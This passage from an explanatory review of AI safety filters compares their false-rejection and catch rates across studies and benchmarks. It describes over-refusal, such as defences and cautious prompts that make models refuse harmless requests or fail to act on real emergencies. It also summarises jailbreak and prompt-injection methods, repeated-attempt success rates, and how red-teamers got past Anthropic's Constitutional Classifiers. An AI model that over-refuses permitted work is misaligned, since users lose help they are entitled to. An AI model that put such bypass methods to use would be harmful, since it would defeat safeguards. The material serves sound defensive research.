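One remedy is to have a second judge review every call the first one blocks, and to reject the call only if both agree. With the stacked filters in the opening section, either one could reject a request alone. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed the calls that Qwen3.5-9B blocked, the false-rejection rate fell to 1.9% in Chinese and 6.7% in English, and the pair still caught about 92% of attacks. The pair typically took about three seconds per call, while the robot's rules took less than a microsecond.

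Ge's judges are small or fairly old models. Yang tested newer ones on 189 actions written independently of the filter's rules. The published percentages imply that 58 of these actions were legitimate. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged 1.7% of them, GPT-5.5 flagged 6.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none, although with only 58 actions, Sonnet's true rate could be as high as about 5%. On an older set with 188 legitimate actions, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 19.7% and Opus 4.8 flagged 1.6%. Newer judges can therefore be much better, but a low error rate on one set of actions doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

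Yang's rules show that rule-based filters can also flag legitimate actions. Most of the rules look for patterns in the text of a command. They flagged 2.1% of legitimate actions in the older set and 22.4% in the unfamiliar one, where they also missed 53% of the dangerous actions. Adding more rules reduced the misses to 33% but left the false flags at 22.4%. The robot's filter had no false flags because it had reliable structured facts and a clear boundary to check against, and a rule that has neither can do worse than a judge.

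### Warnings and reviews instead of blocks

When it is unclear whether an action is safe, a filter can return a verdict between allowing and blocking it. Yang's filter has two such verdicts. A warning lets the action run but alerts the operator, and a review pauses the action until a person decides. Like a fallback to a weaker model, both avoid an outright rejection.

On familiar kinds of actions, the rules decide first. The judge can then make the verdict stricter only if its stated confidence exceeds a threshold. An earlier version had no threshold and consulted the judge on every action that the rules didn't block, which raised the share of legitimate actions flagged from 2.3% to 9.0%. The judge decides first on unfamiliar kinds of actions, where the rules do badly.

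In a simulated run of 45,000 actions, the filter blocked no legitimate action outright. The simulation replayed verdicts Yang had already measured, in 30 streams of 1,500 actions, and an unstated share of the actions were attacks. Putting 45,000 into the formula for zero observed events would therefore make the upper bound far too low. Yang also reports that no judge blocked a legitimate action outright on the three underlying test sets, which contain about 379 legitimate actions in total. That gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the rate of such blocks, though one of the three sets had been used for tuning.

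The filter can block a legitimate action by mistake because it can't determine in advance which actions are legitimate. Yang, however, calls the absence of such blocks an invariant that holds by construction.

How often users get a warning or a review matters more to them, but Yang doesn't report this for the 45,000 actions. The closest figures come from the test sets. The combination of rules and judge flagged 2.1% of legitimate actions in the older set, and the leading judge flagged 1.7% (one of 58) in the unfamiliar set. All of these flags were warnings or reviews rather than blocks. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 20 legitimate actions to finish a task has about a 35% chance of at least one interruption or alert at the 2.1% rate.

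How much that matters depends on the mix of warnings and reviews, which Yang doesn't report. A warning takes only a glance to read, although Axelsson's worry that security officers stop reading alarms applies here too. A review stops the work until somebody answers, so an agent that needs a review overnight, when nobody is there, is blocked until morning. A dangerous action that gets only a warning still runs, and Yang rightly counts those cases as misses.

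The filter also reuses its past verdicts as precedents, so its error rates can drift. When those verdicts came from a single judge, accuracy on actions related to system monitoring fell from 81% to 78%. Keeping only verdicts on which two judges agreed raised it to 93%, but discarded 38% of the candidate precedents.

### A gate that acts only on suspicious text

*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) studies agents that dispatch emergency services, send public alerts and look up citizens' records. Wrongly blocking one of their actions could lead to a death. The paper's gate compares incoming text, such as a caller's report, with a fixed list of patterns typical of manipulation. If any pattern matches, the gate sends every consequential tool call to a human.

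They prove that the gate adds no over-refusal on clean input, where over-refusal means failing to act on a real emergency. "Clean" means that no pattern matches and that the agent makes no overly broad request for records. Under those conditions the gate never acts, so the proof is correct but says little. (The second condition is redundant. The gate considers how broad a request is only after a pattern has matched, and a match is already enough to trigger it. A broad request with no suspicious text goes straight through.)

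An operator would want to know how often honest reports match a pattern, but Yusuf and colleagues give no separate rate for such matches. A caller who says "ignore my last message, the fire has spread" might well match a pattern, and the theorem doesn't cover that caller.

The experiments compared agents with no defence, agents prompted to escalate when in doubt, and agents inside a wrapper that includes the gate. The table shows how often each agent failed to act on a genuine emergency.

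| Main model | No defence | Cautious prompt | Wrapper with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 100% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% | 37.5% |

Even with the wrapper, the agents failed to act on 35% to 44% of real emergencies. Yusuf and colleagues attribute the failures that remain on clean input to the main model. Phrasing had a large effect, with Haiku failing on 18% of emergencies in call transcripts and 83% of those in terse disaster reports. The two larger models ran on only 45 scenarios, and GPT-5's seemingly large improvement is consistent with a drop from five failures in eight emergencies to three in eight.

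The cautious prompt was clearly not worth using. Yusuf and colleagues show that such a prompt increases total harm whenever the emergencies it newly misses do more harm than the attacks it prevents would have done. On Sonnet it prevented one successful attack but made the agent fail in every urgent emergency. However, the attacks were weak. They succeeded at most 3.7% of the time without any defence, which makes it hard to show that a gate works. One attack that succeeded against Sonnet matched none of the patterns and also got past the gate.

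GPT-5's cloud provider, Microsoft Azure, also applied a content filter, which blocked 11 to 15 prompts in each condition before they reached the model. Some of the blocked prompts described real emergencies. Counting those as failures raises GPT-5's over-refusal rate from 62.5% to 66.7% without a defence, and from 37.5% to 44.4% with the wrapper. Both increases are consistent with the filter blocking one emergency out of nine.

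More attacks could also make the gate delay responses to genuine reports. If an attacker adds suspicious text to a report of a real fire, the gate holds back the fire engine until a human approves it, even when the main model has ignored the added text and chosen the right response. Yusuf and colleagues count this hand-over as successful containment, which is reasonable if a dispatcher can review it immediately. But they don't measure the wait, and each additional report with injected text would lengthen the queue.

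## Published filters tested on attacks and on harmless prompts

Researchers mostly test chatbot filters on public sets of prompts, so that other teams can repeat the tests. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023 with a paper on automated jailbreaks, contains 520 openly harmful requests. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest in 2024. It contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo, and 200 unsafe prompts that look similar. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released the same year, is a larger set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

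These tests can measure how far the share of attacks a filter catches drops when attackers switch to a stronger method, and how many harmless requests a stricter defence rejects. None of them simulates a growing number of attacks.

### Six filters and ten jailbreak methods

Xin and colleagues tested ten published jailbreak methods on seven models and recorded which of six filters detected the attacks. Four of the filters, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, PromptGuard and InjecGuard, are models trained to classify text. GradSafe uses signals inside a model as it processes the prompt, and o3 is a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, used here as a judge. The attacks started from 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic.

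The table gives the share of prompts that each filter flagged on input. The first five rows cover attacks on GPT-4-Turbo, with one method from each attack family.

| Prompts | OpenAI | Llama Guard | PromptGuard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic search (Adaptive) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Written by another LLM (TAP) | 61% | 69% | 100% | 24% | 79% | 97% |
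| Disguised wording (ReNeLLM) | 34% | 92% | 97% | 85% | 3% | 97% |
| Code-based (CodeChameleon) | 1% | 39% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Several messages (Crescendo) | 76% | 96% | 100% | 45% | 97% | 96% |
| Harmful, no jailbreak | 77% | 96% | 100% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Harmless, same topics | 5% | 6% | 100% | 6% | 12% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack method they tried. PromptGuard's results alone support that conclusion, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so it did no better than a program that rejects everything. *GuardrailAgent* reports a false-rejection rate of 0.6% for a filter also called PromptGuard. The two teams may have used different versions or counted different labels as a rejection, since PromptGuard sorts text into benign, injected and jailbreak.

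The conclusion also holds without PromptGuard, because o3 caught 93% to 100% of the attacks on GPT-4-Turbo, depending on the method. But o3 wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, and it took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent per conversation. Llama Guard was far faster and wrongly flagged 6%, but it missed most of the code-based attacks when it checked the prompts. It did better when it checked the model's answers, flagging 77% of them, probably because an answer is harder to disguise than a request.

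The harmless prompts in the last row are more sensitive than those in ordinary use. A typical one asks how bomb technology has evolved, or for a poem about the Holocaust. Llama Guard's rate is 6% here and 1.83% in *HE-Guardrail*, while GradSafe's is 12% here and 0.17% there. The attacks were also weaker than they could have been, because most of the methods were developed without considering filters, and Xin and colleagues had too small a budget to make many attempts.

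### Combining filters combines their errors

An operator can't choose the right filter for each attack, because nobody knows which method the next attacker will use. To benefit from the finding that some filter catches nearly everything, the operator has to run several and reject whatever any of them flags. If the filters make independent mistakes and have false-rejection rates F₁ to Fₖ, together they wrongly reject

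1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₖ)

of legitimate requests. Five filters at 2% each reject 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, even though each would look acceptable alone.

The formula gives a combined rejection rate of 36.5% on harmless prompts for the five filters that Xin and colleagues tested besides PromptGuard. The real rate could be as low as 14%, if o3 rejects every harmless prompt that the other four reject, or as high as 43%, if no two filters reject the same one. Some overlap is likely, because many of the errors involved words like "bomb" and "Nazi". Adding the other four filters to o3 could raise the catch rate on attacks against GPT-4-Turbo by at most seven percentage points, because o3 alone missed no more than 7% of the attacks from any method.

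A cheaper pair, Llama Guard and OpenAI's service, would wrongly reject between 6% and 11% of the harmless prompts but, when screening inputs, would catch at most 40% of the code-based attacks. Xin and colleagues suggest these two filters for routine use and o3 for high-stakes cases, and don't propose running all the filters at once.

Attackers can also try to make filters reject other people's harmless requests, as the opening section described. Zhang, Xiong and Mao note, however, that users can find and remove the trigger by inspecting their own software and its configuration files.

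### One filter in front of a small model

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured how adding a filter affects a complete system. The filter was Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. They placed it in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that, without a filter, answers most harmful requests, and used it to estimate how likely each prompt was to be harmful.

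The study compared the model alone with two filtered versions. The simple version blocked any prompt with a score of at least 0.5. The tiered version blocked prompts with scores of at least 0.9 and let through those below 0.3. For scores in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev then judged whether that answer was harmful.

| Configuration | AdvBench answered, of 520 | XSTest unsafe answered, of 200 | XSTest safe not answered, of 250 |
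|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 349 | 178 | 3 |
| Simple input filter | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| Tiered filter | 3 | 37 | 10 |

The simple filter stopped almost all answers to AdvBench prompts, but the share of safe XSTest prompts left unanswered rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. Jev caused 24 of these 27 unanswered prompts, and the model itself refused the other three. With only 250 prompts, the true rate could be between about 7.5% and 15%.

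An answer here means any response that reached the user without a typical refusal phrase, so the counts somewhat overstate the harm. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

The tiered filter made 17 fewer false rejections than the simple filter but answered 23 more harmful prompts, mostly because its threshold was more permissive. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the simple filter's threshold to 0.765, it wrongly rejected 10 of the 250 safe prompts, the same number as the tiered filter, and answered 14.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with 18.5% for the tiered filter. The second check contributed little, blocking seven answers to harmful prompts and six to safe ones out of the 79 it reviewed.

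Carefully tuning all three thresholds made the tiered filter slightly better than the simple one, but only on the prompts used for tuning. When the two researchers tuned both filters on 60% of the prompts with a limit of 10% false rejections, each wrongly rejected 14 of the 100 safe prompts in the remaining 40%. With so few prompts, chance could explain why the filters exceeded the limit, though Tehabsim and colleagues' detector also exceeded its limit on prompts from a new source.

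### Why the benchmarks mislead in both directions

A false-rejection rate of 10.8% would be intolerable for a general chatbot, but most users would see a much lower rate because few people ask questions like those in XSTest. Röttger and colleagues chose the prompts because they might set off a crude safeguard. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1% of someone's requests resemble XSTest, and a filter wrongly rejects 10.8% of those and 0.1% of everything else, it wrongly rejects about 0.2% of that person's requests overall. Someone who asks about violence or drugs every day would face a rate much closer to the XSTest figure.

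AdvBench has the opposite problem. Its prompts are openly harmful, and Jev gave them an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold stops them. The unsafe XSTest prompts averaged 0.87, and many more of them got through when the threshold rose. Neither set contains jailbreaks. In Xin and colleagues' results, Llama Guard's catch rate fell from 96% on plain harmful prompts to 39% on the code-based attacks, and GradSafe's fell from 97% to zero. InjecGuard's rose from 47% to 100%, presumably because its makers trained it to spot manipulated prompts, not harmful topics.

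Jev may hold up better than GradSafe did. Cognetti and Krishnamachari mention a separate study that found Jev to be a strong input filter under adversarial manipulation, but their own result of 2 of 520 only covers harmful requests made in plain words.

### Eleven defences on six models

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven defences on six small open models. It uses the safe and unsafe XSTest prompts and a sample of harmless queries from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with volunteers, so results on XSTest can be compared with results on real users' questions. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

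Only some of these defences are filters. Llama Guard checks the answer. The perplexity check is an input filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, since some automated attacks look like gibberish. With Self-Exam the main model reviews its own answer, and with Self-Defend it examines the request before answering. Intention Analysis makes the model identify what the user wants before it answers, and PriorityGoal instructs it to put safety ahead of helpfulness.

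For two of the six models, the table gives the share of unsafe prompts each system accepted and the share of safe prompts it fully refused.

| Defence | Mistral: unsafe accepted | Mistral: Open Assistant refused | Mistral: XSTest refused | Qwen2: unsafe accepted | Qwen2: Open Assistant refused | Qwen2: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
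| Llama Guard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| Self-Exam | 25.6% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 14.0% | 3.2% | 21.6% |
| Perplexity check | 27.5% | 43.3% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 43.3% | 18.4% |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 18.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 80.8% | 0.5% | 36.6% | 52.4% |

Self-Defend let through the fewest unsafe prompts, but with Mistral it also refused four in five of the safe XSTest prompts and two thirds of ordinary queries. It was far more selective with Llama 3.1, where unsafe acceptances fell from 7.5% to 1.5% and it fully refused 4.4% of ordinary queries and 17.2% of the XSTest prompts. Providers therefore can't assume that a defence will have the same refusal rate on different models.

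Self-Exam on Qwen2 refused 21.6% of the alarming prompts and 3.2% of the ordinary ones, which fits the argument about XSTest. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* reports as a general finding that over-refusal is consistently worse on XSTest, but the results for the perplexity check contradict this. With each of the six models, it refused between 42% and 45% of ordinary queries and at most about 20% of XSTest. XSTest consists of short, tidy questions, while real people make typing errors and paste in fragments, and a language model may well assign these a low probability. So XSTest overstates the false rejections of a defence that reacts to alarming content, and it can understate those of a defence that reacts to something else.

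Despite these numbers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues say rule-based checks like this one are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because the perplexity check barely affects accuracy on exam-style benchmarks and takes few resources to run. But exam questions are a poor test of this filter, which tends to wrongly reject untidy writing. The check also barely reduced the share of unsafe prompts accepted, by half a percentage point on Mistral and one point on Qwen2. On these figures, it would reject more than two in five ordinary queries for almost no gain in safety.

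Defences can also make models partially refuse more ordinary queries. With Intention Analysis, Mistral's full refusals of ordinary queries rose only from 2.0% to 2.8% compared with no defence, but its partial refusals rose from 3.5% to 12.7%. For some models, the published partial rates evidently include full refusals. Phi-3.5, with a defence that breaks the prompt into unusual fragments, has 40.2% full and 70.9% partial refusals on ordinary queries, which add up to more than 100%. Mistral's partial rates exclude full refusals, since several of them are lower than the full rates.

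Small differences in the table mean little. On DeepSeek, the share of unsafe prompts accepted rose from 18.1% to 20.1% after Llama Guard was added, even though Llama Guard can only withhold answers. Unless the setup changed something else, that rise reflects variation in the answers or the grading. A low refusal rate also doesn't rule out other damage. PriorityGoal looks excellent on Mistral, but with Llama 3.1 it more than tripled the acceptance of unsafe prompts and cut accuracy on school math problems from 81% to 8%.

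### Making the model itself more cautious

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tried to get more protection from the main model without retraining all of it. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves. They trained theirs on about 18,000 invented conversations and stories in which an AI follows the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They then subtracted the effect of similar training on a handbook about careful work, to remove changes in style that had nothing to do with values. The training text contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. (Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, despite the similar name, are separate filters.)

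On Qwen3.5-4B, the adapters raised the share of multi-message attacks that the model withstood by about 30 percentage points. They also raised refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench by 10 to 18 points. Lowet and Kurzeja counted a partial refusal as half a refusal, so a 10-point rise could mean full refusals of another 10% of prompts or partial refusals of another 20%.

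An older technique, refusal steering, pushes the model's internal state in a direction associated with refusing. It increased refusals by an amount within the same range, but improved security against multi-message attacks by less than a third as much. Methods that add similar numbers of refusals can therefore differ in how much they improve security, and a provider willing to accept extra refusals should compare methods on that improvement.

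The operator can also change an adapter's strength during use. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising it only in sessions where a monitor detects persistent attacks, so that other users wouldn't notice. The refusal rate would then rise directly with the number of attempts, but only in the sessions the monitor flags. A legitimate user flagged by mistake would face the full increase in refusals. Lowet and Kurzeja measured the trade-off at different strengths but didn't test such a monitor, and their models had at most eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading commercial system has.

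### Refusing harmful and harmless prompts

Cui and colleagues reported in their 2024 OR-Bench paper that models which refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 open models between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. The old pattern, in which models that refuse more harmless prompts give fewer unsafe answers, would have produced a strongly negative correlation. Some models do fit it. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and answered 29.7% unsafely. But Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, with 0.8% refused and 0.2% unsafe, and Airavata, a model for Hindi, did badly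 on both, with 40.7% refused and 11.7% unsafe.

The two correlations measure slightly different things. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless reply to a harmful prompt as safe even if the model didn't refuse, and several of their models gave almost no unsafe answers, which leaves little variation to correlate. With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.40. That rules out a link as strong as the one in 2024, but not a moderate one, so their claim that a model's refusal rate is essentially uninformative about its vulnerability is too strong. The models they name date from about 2023 to early 2025.

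Average refusal rates also hide differences between prompts about different groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in a benchmark about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In one example, a related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

For current models, the system card (a provider's report on a model's tests) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 gives both rates. The harmless prompts deal with sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. Tests through the API, the interface for developers, used no system prompt (standing instructions), whereas the model on the Claude.ai website receives one written by Anthropic.

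| Model | API: harmful prompts handled safely | API: harmless prompts refused | Claude.ai: harmful prompts handled safely | Claude.ai: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | not offered | not offered |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.55% |

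On the API, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.1. Five models from one company aren't enough for a firm conclusion, but their results don't repeat the 2024 pattern. Sonnet 5 refused the most harmless prompts and was second worst at handling harmful ones.

The trade-off reappears when only a model's instructions change. All four models handled harmful prompts better on Claude.ai than on the API, but they also refused more harmless ones. Opus 5's refusals of harmless prompts rose fivefold, though only to about one in 200. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in an experiment that strengthened the internal signals behind refusal. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strengths. Strengthening the signals further mostly added refusals of harmless prompts.

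Better training can make a new model refuse more attacks and fewer harmless prompts than its predecessor, but making an existing model stricter is still likely to increase false refusals. Training doesn't always improve both rates. Anthropic reports that on security-related coding tasks, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Models that take spoken requests seem to lag behind. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of harmless audio queries that seem harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%.

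### Success over repeated attempts

All the results so far either count single attempts or use however many attempts the attack method involves. Few providers publish how attack success grows with repeated attempts. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score, and the documents from Google and Meta don't give results by number of attempts.

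The published figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. They measure whether the attack succeeded against the model, which sometimes had extra safeguards, not whether a particular filter caught it. They can still be used to test the opening section's formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and TechFeed give results for newer models at 1 and 15 attempts on a later benchmark. TechFeed reports that this benchmark replaced the older one because Claude models had become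 nearly impossible to tell apart on the older one.

| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and for Opus 4.5 the gap is much wider by the hundredth attempt. A hundred real attempts achieved about as much as 21 independent ones would have. The success rate per attempt averaged about 4% over the first ten attempts, then about 0.65% over the next ninety in cases where the first ten had failed.

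The likely reason is the clustering described in the opening section. The easy combinations of attack and task succeed within a few attempts, and those that remain are harder than average. The formula 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ flattens as q grows, so whenever q varies between cases, applying the formula to the average q gives a higher result than applying it to each case and then averaging. The measured curve therefore falls below the one the formula gives.

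Attack success can vary greatly even within one model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. A simple average of the two settings would be 8.9% at the first attempt and 39.3% within 200, where the formula would predict almost certain success. That average would overstate the risk for an operator of the coding tool and understate it for an operator of the graphical one.

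Persistence therefore helps an attacker less than the formula suggests, but fifteen attempts still multiplied the success rate by about six for GPT-5.6 Sol and by ten for Opus 5. The later benchmark also draws on a collection of 1,130 attacks, so it may understate how often an attacker who adapts would succeed. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still more than half.

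## Constitutional Classifiers: a fixed limit on refusals under growing red-teaming

Anthropic protects its Claude models with filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which look for requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Like the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, these filters have a threshold set by a false-rejection budget, the share of ordinary conversations that Anthropic will accept rejecting by mistake. Attackers can't change the threshold by trying harder, so unless Anthropic changes the filter, more red-teaming should lead to more jailbreaks rather than more rejections of harmless requests.

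### From written rules to a trained filter

Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of rules in plain English. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes one for chemical weapons. It lists harmful topics, such as getting hold of restricted chemicals, and a much larger number of harmless ones, such as school chemistry or the chemistry of baking. Without the harmless list, a filter could easily learn to flag all chemistry.

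A version of Claude that has not been trained to refuse requests generates example requests and answers on every topic. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates more attacks. Anthropic adds harmless queries from contractors, then trains another Claude model on all of this data to score how harmful a text is. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate a new training set without waiting for real attacks.

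The 2025 system had an input filter for the request and an output filter for the answer. The output filter updated its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and cut the answer off once the score passed a threshold. This let users read the answer as Claude wrote it, but created many chances for a false alarm. Answers in a sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged 607 tokens. If errors were independent, keeping the false-rejection rate at 0.1% per answer would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 600,000 per token. Scores for neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, so the real requirement is much looser, but one brief spike in the score could still end a harmless answer.

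### Setting the limit on WildChat

To set the threshold, Anthropic uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. For a limit of 0.1%, it chooses the score that only one WildChat conversation in a thousand exceeds.

For the 2025 version, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within several limits on rejections. The filters could raise the rejection rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-message WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look unsafe. On single WildChat messages, the false-rejection rate could be at most 5%. By 2026, Anthropic was using a much stricter limit of 0.1% on WildChat.

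This controls only the false-rejection rate for people like WildChat's users. The overall rejection rate can still rise when violations become more common, as in the opening section's table.

### The first generation, and a week of public attacks

Anthropic's prototype filter rejected about 44% of normal Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten banned questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody managed all ten, which isn't very surprising given how much the filter rejected.

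Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and made the training data more varied. Under the same rules, the improved filter rejected about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, roughly a twenty-fifth of the prototype's rate, and stopped more of the prompts in a sample from the red-teamers. But the red-teamers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and no one had yet tried to beat the improved filter specifically.

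Anthropic then trained another version of the filters on the chemical-weapons rules alone and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks. The filters reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's post on the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

Anthropic counts a filter's rejections as refusals. Refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that Anthropic says was not statistically significant. Because a filter can only add rejections to the model's own refusals, this means the sample was too small to measure the effect precisely, not that the filters had no effect. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

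In February 2025 Anthropic put a filtered Claude online for a week and invited the public to break it. Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout, which makes this about the closest published test of persistence against a fixed threshold. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions had more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

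Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days into the demonstration, which may have attracted more skilled attackers. The five days may therefore reflect the attackers' skill as well as the number of attempts. Attackers also had the help of an automatic grader, which showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while someone trying to make a real weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory.

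### How the 2026 system works

Further red-teaming exposed a weakness in the output filter. It checked Claude's answer without the request, so an attacker could get Claude to write something that looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the redesign, which Anthropic later extended for Claude Fable 5.

A single "exchange classifier" replaced the two separate filters. It checked the request first, then checked the answer in the context of the request, in small batches as Claude wrote it. This made the filter harder to bypass but increased the computation it needed by half, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

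**Screening with a smaller model.** To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a model about a third of the size in front of the exchange classifier. The small model screens all traffic and passes on the roughly 10% that looks suspicious, and only the larger one can reject. When the small model wrongly flags an exchange, this therefore usually adds computing time without causing a refusal. Because both stages must flag an exchange, the pair can't reject more than the second stage would alone. Cunningham and colleagues had set that stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

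**Using Claude's own activations.** The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe. While Claude writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe multiplies them by fixed weights and adds up the results. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. In training, its score at token t is

z(t) = average of (w · a + b) over the last 16 tokens

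where a stands for the activations at a token, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents a single odd word from ending a harmless answer.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph, because half of the exchanges containing it are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to e^z(t). Tokens with low scores then add very little to the training loss, while a high score in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

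When the probe's score passes a first threshold, which happens in about 5.5% of traffic, an exchange classifier also scores the exchange. The system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability of harm. If the probe estimates a 90% probability, the combined estimate is about 30% when the classifier's estimate is 1%, and about 86% when it is 80%. Out of 100,000 exchanges, roughly 5,500 reach the classifier and 50 are rejected, so the system clears more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flags.

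In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe combined with a classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers combined. The probe's scores were also less similar to the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were to each other. This fits the opening section's point that a second filter helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

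### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, starting with their own rebuild of the first generation. Red-teamers had to extract answers to eight banned questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Production traffic rejected | Red-teaming queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
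|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 150 |
| Two-stage | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 27.8 |
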